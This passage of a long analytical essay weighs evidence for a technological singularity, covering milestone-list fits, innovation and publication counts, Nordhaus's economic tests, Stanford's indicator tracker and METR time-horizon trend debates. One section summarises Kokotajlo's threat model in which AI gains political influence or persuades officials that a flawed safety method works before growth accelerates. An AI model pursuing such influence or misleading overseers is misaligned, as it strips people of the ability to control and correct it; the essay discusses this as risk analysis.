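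Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list puts new milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could offer deep learning for 2012 and mRNA vaccines for 2020, but Modis counts only one milestone in that period. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, no one can show whether the formula's dates are right.

David LePoire, who studies long-run patterns in history, takes a position between Kurzweil's and Modis's. In a post for Science 2.0, he writes that the last few milestones left it unclear whether the curve was heading for a singularity or levelling off. He suggests an equation that combines the two:

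dy/dt = k·[y(1 − y)]²,

where y is the level as a share of its ceiling. While y is small, growth is almost hyperbolic. It is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows. Suppose the level passes 10% of the ceiling in year 0 and turns in year 100. A forecaster in year 0 who took the curve for a pure hyperbola would expect the singularity in year 93. If a ceiling exists, then, the singularity date can be a fair estimate of the downward turn, which supports Korotayev's reading. But growth far below the ceiling looks much the same whether or not there is one.

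LePoire leans towards the view that the turn has already begun. He notes that the Genuine Progress Indicator, which adjusts output for things like environmental damage, peaked in the mid-1970s, though he calls the connection arguable. He also notes that life, humans and civilisation began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. The next stages in that series would last five years and then about two days, which he says "obviously will not happen".

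Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, doubt that the date means anything. They explain the hyperbola by assuming that new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so each milestone makes further milestones more likely. In their fits, each milestone raises the rate of new ones by 67% for Modis's list and 84% for Panov's. The total reaches infinity at a finite date if each addition takes effect instantly, but if the model moves forward in steps, the total still grows explosively while remaining finite on every date. The stepwise version is more realistic because real inventions arrive one at a time.

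Their model also contains no limiting factor, such as scarce resources, so its singularity date can't show when a limit will slow progress. They add that statistical error makes the date almost impossible to estimate reliably. For example, a forecaster using world population in Charlemagne's time would have expected the singularity in 300 years, and one in Napoleon's time in only 30. On their analysis, the 2027 date isn't evidence for an explosion or a slowdown.

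### Who chooses the milestones?

A list of milestones can follow a hyperbola even if the pace of change was constant, as long as people pick events more sparingly the further back they look. Suppose a historian in the year 2000 picks events from 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years earlier. Each gap is half the one before, and the number of milestones per year is exactly 2/(2000 − t), where t is the year. Korotayev's formulas have almost the same form. A historian who chose events in the same way in 1900 would get a singularity in 1900.

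Modis has acknowledged the problem. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern by itself. He also noticed that Sagan, whose calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, seemed to choose events to fill its time slots. Modis's own procedure has a similar weakness. He sorted the 302 dates into time slots that get proportionally longer further back, and chose their widths so that each would contain one cluster. Slots like these tend to produce steadily shrinking gaps between milestones.

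He argues that people don't forget events of the highest importance, and that the fit depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for anyone to have forgotten a major one. This reasonably answers the worry about memory, but six milestones give only five gaps to determine a curve with three adjustable numbers, and the lasting importance of recent events is the hardest to judge.

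Korotayev had serious doubts about the choice of events too. He was persuaded because Modis and Panov had worked independently, with no sources in common, and still produced nearly the same equation. But between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. If both had recorded a real series of revolutions, they should have agreed on the events as well as the equation. Agreement on the equation alone is what one would expect if both chose fewer events the further back they went, at a similar rate.

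Changing the list or the method moves the date a long way.

| Fit | Date | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's fit to 13 transitions chosen by Richard Coren | 1860 | Downward turn |
| Sergey Grinchenko's fit to his own list (2001) | 1981 | Singularity, then slowing |
| Modis's 28 milestones (2002) | 1990 | Downward turn |
| Panov's fit to his own list (2005) | 2004 | Singularity |
| Modis's 14 milestones (2025) | About 2015 | Downward turn |
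| Korotayev's fit to Panov's list (2018) | 2027 | Singularity, read as a downward turn |
| Korotayev's fit to Modis's list (2018) | 2029 | Singularity, read as a downward turn |

Modis called the 1860 result "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990. A difference of 130 years is tiny on the scale of the universe's history, but far too large for estimating how many decades remain. Panov's list gives 2004 or 2027, depending on the method. Apart from 1860, every date in the table is within about 20 years of its publication, as one would expect if the lists mainly reflect how the past looks from the present.

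Hardly anyone doubts that technology has changed faster since 1800 than it did in the Stone Age. But the lists can't show whether the inflection point falls in 1990 or 2030, or whether there is one at all.

### Innovations per head

A longer list leaves less room to choose which milestones to include. For *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took 7,200 innovations from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number in each period by world population. He concluded that the rate of innovations per person peaked in 1873. A model in which technology has an economic limit fitted his data better than one in which it grows exponentially forever. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of the limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

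The projection depends on the shape of the curve as much as on the peak. A logistic curve with its inflection point in 1873 that stood at 85% of its limit in 2005 would reach 90% in 2040 and 95% in 2097. Nobody can check whether technology reached 90% of its limit in 2018, because only the model defines that limit.

Huebner also used US patents per head. According to Reason (2005), these peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. A recovery that large is hard to reconcile with steady decline. Patents are also a doubtful measure because, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes, patent law changed a lot over the period. The same article reports that in 2012 a researcher named Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a separate survey of achievement. That makes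 it less likely that the peak is a quirk of one reference book, though historians may share the same blind spots.

Most of the argument is about what the peak means. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, took it to show that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. That could happen simply because population grew fastest in places where few people had the chance to do research. A review that MetaFilter (2005) quoted accepted the decline but suggested that as technology meets more of people's needs, they may lose interest in developing it and turn to personal growth.

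Dividing by population also changes what is measured. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so innovations per head could fall by more than three quarters without any drop in the number per year. The rate per head reflects more about how productive people are as inventors, while the total is the better guide to how fast technology advances, because an invention can benefit everyone however many people there are.

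Huebner's catalogue probably has the opposite bias from the short lists. Someone choosing 28 milestones is tempted to include recent developments that seem exciting, while the editors of a reference book may leave out recent work until its importance is clear. A book from 2004 could therefore miss much of the 1990s, but a delay of a few decades can't explain a peak in 1873.

### Scientific publications

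Counting scientific papers avoids having to judge which discoveries matter. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price did this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that many measures of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries, which is at least a hundredfold growth per century. Price pointed out that at this rate scientists would eventually outnumber people, so growth had to follow an S-curve. He thought science had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

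In *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2015), Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz tested for changes in the growth rate. They counted the works that modern papers cite, by year of publication, and found three phases. Growth was below 1% a year until the mid-1700s, 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and 8–9% until about 2010. Price's midpoint falls early in the fastest phase.

Citations exaggerate this acceleration, because scientists mostly cite recent work, much as compilers of milestones forget old events. In 2021 Bornmann, Mutz and Robin Haunschild counted publications instead of citations in four databases and found average growth of 4.1% a year, which doubles output every 17 years. That is still far too fast for Price's forecast, because a quantity at the midpoint of a logistic curve can only double once more, and at 4.1% a year the number of papers would have grown elevenfold between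 1950 and 2010.

Price was right that the number of scientists can't outgrow the population forever, but he wrongly inferred that the limit was close. In 1963 most countries had barely begun to train scientists, so the number could keep growing for decades before there were too few people left to train. Continued growth in papers doesn't show that discovery has kept pace, however. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort must keep doubling just to hold productivity growth steady, which suggests that each paper now contributes less.

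## Do economic statistics show a take-off beginning?

Economic statistics weight each advance by what people pay for it, whereas a count of papers or inventions gives trivial and great advances the same weight. Total output is a poor early sign of a take-off because it rises and falls with recessions and immigration, and because a new machine has to be in wide use before it changes the total. Some economists therefore look for ratios that should move first if machines are starting to replace labour. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) identified these ratios and checked them against US data.

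### Can machines replace labour?

Nordhaus's argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1.25% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1.25.

When the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines as machines get cheaper. Some of what those machines produce pays for more and better machines, and growth speeds up without limit. When the elasticity is below 1, the share spent on machines shrinks, and the economy eventually grows only as fast as the labour it still needs.

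Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and machines that improve by 10% a year. Little seems to happen for decades, but growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rise ever faster, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

The evidence on the elasticity gives little reason to expect this. Nordhaus found that estimates for capital and labour can't be reliably told apart from 1. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, writes that most estimates are well below 1, though he also reports an argument by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that AI will raise the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. For example, if machines instantly do nine hours of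 a ten-hour project, the project still takes an hour.

### Nordhaus's six tests

| Test | Expected before a singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
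| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeding up | No broad rise | Negative |

The first three follow directly from the model. The fourth assumes that the stock of machines grows faster than the output they produce, and the fifth that firms mostly buy the fastest-improving capital, meaning computers and software. The sixth addresses an objection from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the gains from digital technology. If statisticians were undercounting improvements in computers, the missing gains should appear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use computers, but Nordhaus didn't find it.

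He also looked for a milder acceleration in consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, the share spent on such goods fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

For the two tests with positive results, Nordhaus extended the trend to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his definition of the singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The share was about 40% in 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 85 years, so he put the date at 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The information-capital test gave a date more than a century away. Nordhaus still concluded that the singularity "is not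 near" in the version he published in 2021.

The 2100 date is fragile. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 2215. He also counted all income other than pay as capital's, including rent and the earnings of the self-employed, and noted that some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error. A straight-line projection is also an odd choice for a process that speeds up in the model.

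A more basic problem is that the date comes from two tests when the others failed. *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about the 2015 draft, counted four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign. If the model doesn't describe the US economy, 80% is not a meaningful threshold, and the year when capital's share reaches it is not evidence about a singularity.

### Stanford's tracker

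Nordhaus hoped that others would keep a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now does so every month, using 12 US indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's ideas and adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and a measure of how close the economy is to having machines that build machines.

That last measure counts capital's share of spending across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for the owners of its factory, and spends $50 on parts. If the parts supplier pays 40% of its revenue in wages and 60% to its own owners, then capital receives $30 directly and $30 through the parts, or 60% in all. At 100%, nobody in the chain would be paying for labour, and machines could make more machines without it. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses US records of what each industry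 buys from the others, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

The lab grades each indicator in four steps.

1. It converts shares to log-odds, the logarithm of the share divided by what is left over, so that they have no floor or ceiling. Growth rates stay as they are.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to wander from it.
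3. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 in which the trend stopped in 2010 and only the wandering continued.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with those paths. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of a transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th is mild. A value at or below the 20th is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

These were the grades on 1 July 2026.

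| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; capital's share along the supply chain (for electronics, and for the highest-scoring industry); energy use |
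| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". The only change from its June page is that its rating for interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

An indicator can get a strong grade without having bent upward. The simulated paths stop the trend in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old rate moves further and further above them. Suppose a capital share was 40% in 2010 and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, and the simulated paths have a standard deviation of 0.06 in log-odds, or about 1.5 percentage points. By 2026 the share is 43.2%. Its log-odds have risen from −0.405 to −0.274, which is 2.2 standard deviations, so the grade is strong. It would have become strong in about 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, without any change in the trend.

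The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is becoming more automated, but it can't help date an inflection. The lab describes both indicators now graded strong as continuing their historical upward trends.

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the 12 indicators, or 2.4, would be graded mild or strong by chance at any given time. Six are now, more than chance would usually produce if the indicators were independent. But three of the six measure the share of business capital made up of computers, software and research, so they tend to rise together.

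Computing equipment's share of business equipment comes closest to showing an upturn that can be dated. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that this share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since climbed back to its early-2000s level. However, the low point came seven years before ChatGPT, and the share has only returned to a level that firms reached around the dot-com boom, when no singularity followed.

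Economists disagree about which way some indicators should move in a take-off. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, so he counted the falling ratio of capital to output as a failed test. Stanford left the ratio out because each unit of capital might produce more and more in an economy of self-improving machines, which would make the ratio fall. Stanford also expects interest rates to rise, because capital becomes more productive and people who think they will soon be rich see little reason to save. Nordhaus thought real interest rates would fall to zero as machines became abundant. The change in July is therefore evidence for a take-off under one theory and against it under the other.

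The supply-chain measure is the most informative of the 12, because explosive growth would come from a closed loop of machines making machines. The measure is flat or falling slightly for electronics, and its highest value in any industry is below the peak reached earlier this century.

### Could the decisive change come before growth rises?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that this could easily come before output accelerates.

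Faster economic growth and a loss of control would both be effects of AI, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. Speeding up the world economy takes years, because firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Gaining political influence, or persuading officials that a flawed safety method works, might take much less time. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it cheap. A government that had such a system might also keep it secret, so that it never appeared in the output figures.

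Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still close to its ancient trend and didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone watching output would have noticed the change too late to resist it. Kokotajlo argues that output is too weakly related to the outcome to be a reliable warning, though he doesn't claim that events must happen in this order.

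One reader replied that Kokotajlo was looking at the wrong output, because growth should accelerate first in the leading countries. The reader cited Britain, whose population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries are a better guide than the world total. The English wage records also suggest an early acceleration, with productivity growth starting in about 1600.

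Even that is too late for output to serve as a warning. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, around 1520. In the same figures, the population of Spain, which made the first great conquests, grew by 0.13% a year between 1500 and 1700, barely faster than the 0.11% before, so a country can gain decisive power over others without its own growth changing much.

For AI, the equivalent of a leading country is a leading sector, and some sectors have changed quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that spending on data centres has climbed sharply and that AI developers now produce a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The price of memory chips has also risen. But these figures mostly reflect how much investors expect from AI, and a boom in building data centres would look the same whether or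 not those expectations turned out to be right.

Employment data are a more direct sign of machines replacing people. In payroll records from 25,000 US firms, Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have shrunk by 3.8% a year since November 2022. In the least exposed occupations, jobs for the same age group grew by 2.0% a year. Among workers of all ages the gap is small, with jobs growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers dispute the cause. A Danish study found a similar pattern by age, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The decline is in a group that made up 7.4% of the workers in the sample, so if AI is the cause, it is the kind of early local change that the reply to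 Kokotajlo predicts.

### The latest growth figures

US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, according to an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, reported in Fortune (2026). He believes that firms spent years reorganising around AI and are now entering a "harvest phase", in which that effort starts to raise output.

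Part of the jump came from a revision to the jobs figures. Statisticians cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference is about a quarter of a percent of US employment, so it could have raised measured productivity growth by up to a quarter of a percentage point without any increase in output.

Changes in who is working also affect measured productivity. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary jobs. If 90 workers each produce $80 an hour and ten each produce $40, the departure of one of the ten raises average output per hour by 0.5%, although nobody is working any better. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that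 the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Even without these doubts, one year of data would prove little. Annual US productivity growth commonly differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. In 2025 it was 1.3 points above average, and growth at least that high would occur by chance in about one year in five. As of 1 July 2026, the lab's tracker still showed no break in labour productivity growth. A real change would have to last several years to stand out from normal variation, and even an upturn that long can fade, as the one in the late 1990s did.

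World output shows even less sign of an upturn. According to the International Monetary Fund, it grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, slightly slower than the 2000 to 2019 average. So the data for the United States and the world don't yet show an upturn distinguishable from the ordinary business cycle.

### From an indicator to a date

If an upturn did appear, these measures could at best date the crossing of a threshold, and only for someone who accepted a particular model. Nordhaus's model shows how much the choice matters. In it, the log-odds of capital's share rise each year by

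(1 − 1/σ) × g,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and g is the growth in effective capital per worker, which counts both the number of machines and their quality. Going from a share of 40% to one of 80% raises the log-odds by 1.79. The table gives the time this takes if g stays at 10% a year.

| Elasticity | Years from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 1.1 | 197 |
| 1.25 | 90 |
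| 1.5 | 54 |
| 2 | 36 |

Existing estimates don't rule out the elasticity in the first row, and AI could push the true value towards the one in the last. The times would also be shorter if g rose over time, as it does in Nordhaus's simulation. More years of data on capital's share can't show which elasticity is right, because the same rise could come from a higher elasticity and slower growth in capital or from a lower elasticity and faster growth.

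A model from Open Philanthropy does not use output growth to measure take-off because, much as Kokotajlo argues, AI abilities might explode while bottlenecks delay their effect on the economy. Instead, it estimates the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the mental work in the economy, weighted by its value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. The median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. But firms take time to adopt new tools, so much of the three years could pass before the extra output appeared in the statistics.

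## Where is the inflection in measures of AI ability?

Tests can measure a new AI system's abilities within weeks of its release, long before the system affects economic statistics. They are therefore the most direct place to look for an inflection in AI progress. A team at the Wharton School dated a slowdown to June 2025, while other analysts see progress speeding up in 2024 and again in late 2025. Much of the dispute concerns a single measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given chance of success.

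### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
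2. The AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
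|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. It also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

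When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. This is partly because the fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. On that curve, doubling a task's length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50% to about 40%, so an error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon by a factor of two.

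Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite also has few long tasks, and that their lengths are more often guesses. She gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

### The bend of 2024

METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Later estimates are close to four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

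On a log scale, this looks like one straight line followed by a steeper one. The bend comes around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. By the strict definition, the bend is a take-off rather than an upward turn, because growth wasn't slowing beforehand.

The bend could partly result from measuring ability by task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a model that allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold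 increases.

The leading models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so the stretch could have distorted the trend just before the bend. The distortion seems small overall, because when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's graph.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a log scale without tilting or bending it. One untested possibility is that METR timed stronger professionals on the harder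 tasks, which could change the doubling time.

### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a logistic curve would have its inflection point far in the future.

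The Wharton team fitted its logistic curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential curve. But METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so comparing errors in minutes favours the logistic curve.

Fitting a curve to the raw values instead of their logarithms gives the newest models nearly all the weight. If the curve misses each model's value by 20%, the error is 27 minutes for GPT-5 and less than a minute for GPT-4. The fit squares these errors, so GPT-5's counts about 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's. Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025, so the inflection date depends mostly on those five points, and the curve has three parameters to fit. On a log scale, a 20% error counts equally for every model.

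The log scale also gives a direct test of the result. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start and reaches half its original value at the inflection point. If the horizon had passed that point in June 2025, its doubling time should have been about twice as long by then as in the early years. Instead, it was about a third shorter. METR also rejects the logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

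The paper's second model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is what reasoning adds, and the two constants set their weights. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues fitted this model to results on individual tasks. In their fit, growth in base ability began to slow on 21 November 2024, and they projected that growth in reasoning would begin to slow on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived as base models were levelling off, and it kept overall ability growing. Without another breakthrough of that size, overall ability would level off too.

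This model is more plausible than the single S-curve because it can produce the faster growth seen after 2024, but the evidence for its shape is weak. Replacing its two logistic curves with exponential ones made the squared error 14 times as large, which the team took as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But that exponential version also had more than eight times the error of METR's plain exponential, even though it can reproduce a plain exponential by setting the reasoning term close to zero. Its poor score must therefore come largely from how the team fitted it.

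Ge and colleagues also prove that if ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it keeps growing until the last curve's inflection point and then levels off. Each S-curve bends downward on a log scale, so their product does too, and its percentage growth rate falls throughout. The proof leaves out the "1 +" in the fitted model, which allows growth to speed up when reasoning arrives.

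### What happened next

The first S-curve failed almost at once because models exceeded its ceiling. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed turn, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling, which is twice the curve's level at the turn, could hardly have been above four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Eleven days after that date, it added Opus 4.6, and even the low end of that model's range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

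Forecasts of continued growth were too low as well. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would have reached about four hours in February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

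The second model takes longer to test because its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026. By then, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the leading models. In November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That counts against a general plateau in 2026, though abilities could still level off later.

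The Wharton argument later became a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, turned the original question into a claim. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past, but the stated goal is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. That more modest claim is much better supported than the date.

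Other S-curve forecasts show how much the result depends on the data. After Opus 4.6 came out, the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* fitted a logistic curve to 13 points and got a ceiling of about 410 hours, some 90 times the highest plausible ceiling for the Wharton curve. The newsletter warned that its curve might be overfitted. The fit also used METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, which METR soon corrected to 12.

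In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modeled successive waves of AI as a sum of logistic curves. They fitted the sum to cumulative counts of well-known AI systems and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Both sets of counts end in 2023, so even the 2024 peak in growth was a forecast. The counts also measure how active the field is, and a year with fewer notable systems could still bring a larger gain in ability.

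### Slowdowns forecast too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gave the Wharton paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. Second place went to solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed installations leveling off, although installations kept growing at the same rate. Third place went to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to ease, but it continued.

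In each case, the forecasters were right that the trend couldn't last forever, but they placed its end at about the time of their own analysis. Alexander concludes that anyone who predicts a slowdown in AI should explain what will cause it and when, using evidence such as data centre growth and how fast algorithms are improving. Otherwise, he thinks they should fall back on Lindy's law.

The Wharton paper only partly meets this demand. It names a cause, the exhaustion of gains from reasoning, but doesn't estimate how far developers can scale up reasoning training. It leaves others to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

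However, Alexander's examples all err in the same direction, by predicting a slowdown too early. Stine's speed curve and von Foerster's population formula made the opposite mistake, because they kept accelerating when growth slowed. A fair list would include both kinds of mistake, but it wouldn't show which is more common. The next few measurements showed that the Wharton date was wrong, and the rising growth rate on a log scale had already given good reason to doubt it.

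### Four shapes that fit equally well

METR's data can't settle the future shape of the curve either. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss (2026) treated the tasks like exam questions, estimating each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability at the same time. His model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The model measures ability on a log scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon.

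All four fitted the data about equally well. The table gives the dates when three of them reach two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
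| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. The S-curve levels off before reaching either task length. In the Wharton curve, the horizon itself follows the S-shape, so its percentage growth slows from the start. In Moss's version, the logarithm of the horizon follows the S-shape, so percentage growth can speed up for a while before the curve levels off.

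Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the singularity. The Bayesian fit started with a prior, a range of dates considered plausible before seeing the data. METR's measurements hardly moved the singularity date from that prior, so any date the model gave would have come almost entirely from Moss's assumptions.

A METR researcher replied that some of the shapes would probably fit badly if Moss included the models from 2019 onwards. Moss then refitted all four to the longer record, and they still scored about the same. The older models added a visible bend that no single smooth curve fits well. He didn't try two straight lines with a break between them.

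Moss also argued that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. METR's researchers answered that their method already allows for much of this. A statistician who works with them said that people had timed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and thought that guessed lengths might have made Moss's figures too low. Under Moss's stricter definition, the projected date for 80% success on one-month tasks is 11 to 20 months later, depending on the curve used.

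### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the bend in four measures of AI ability. The research group fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

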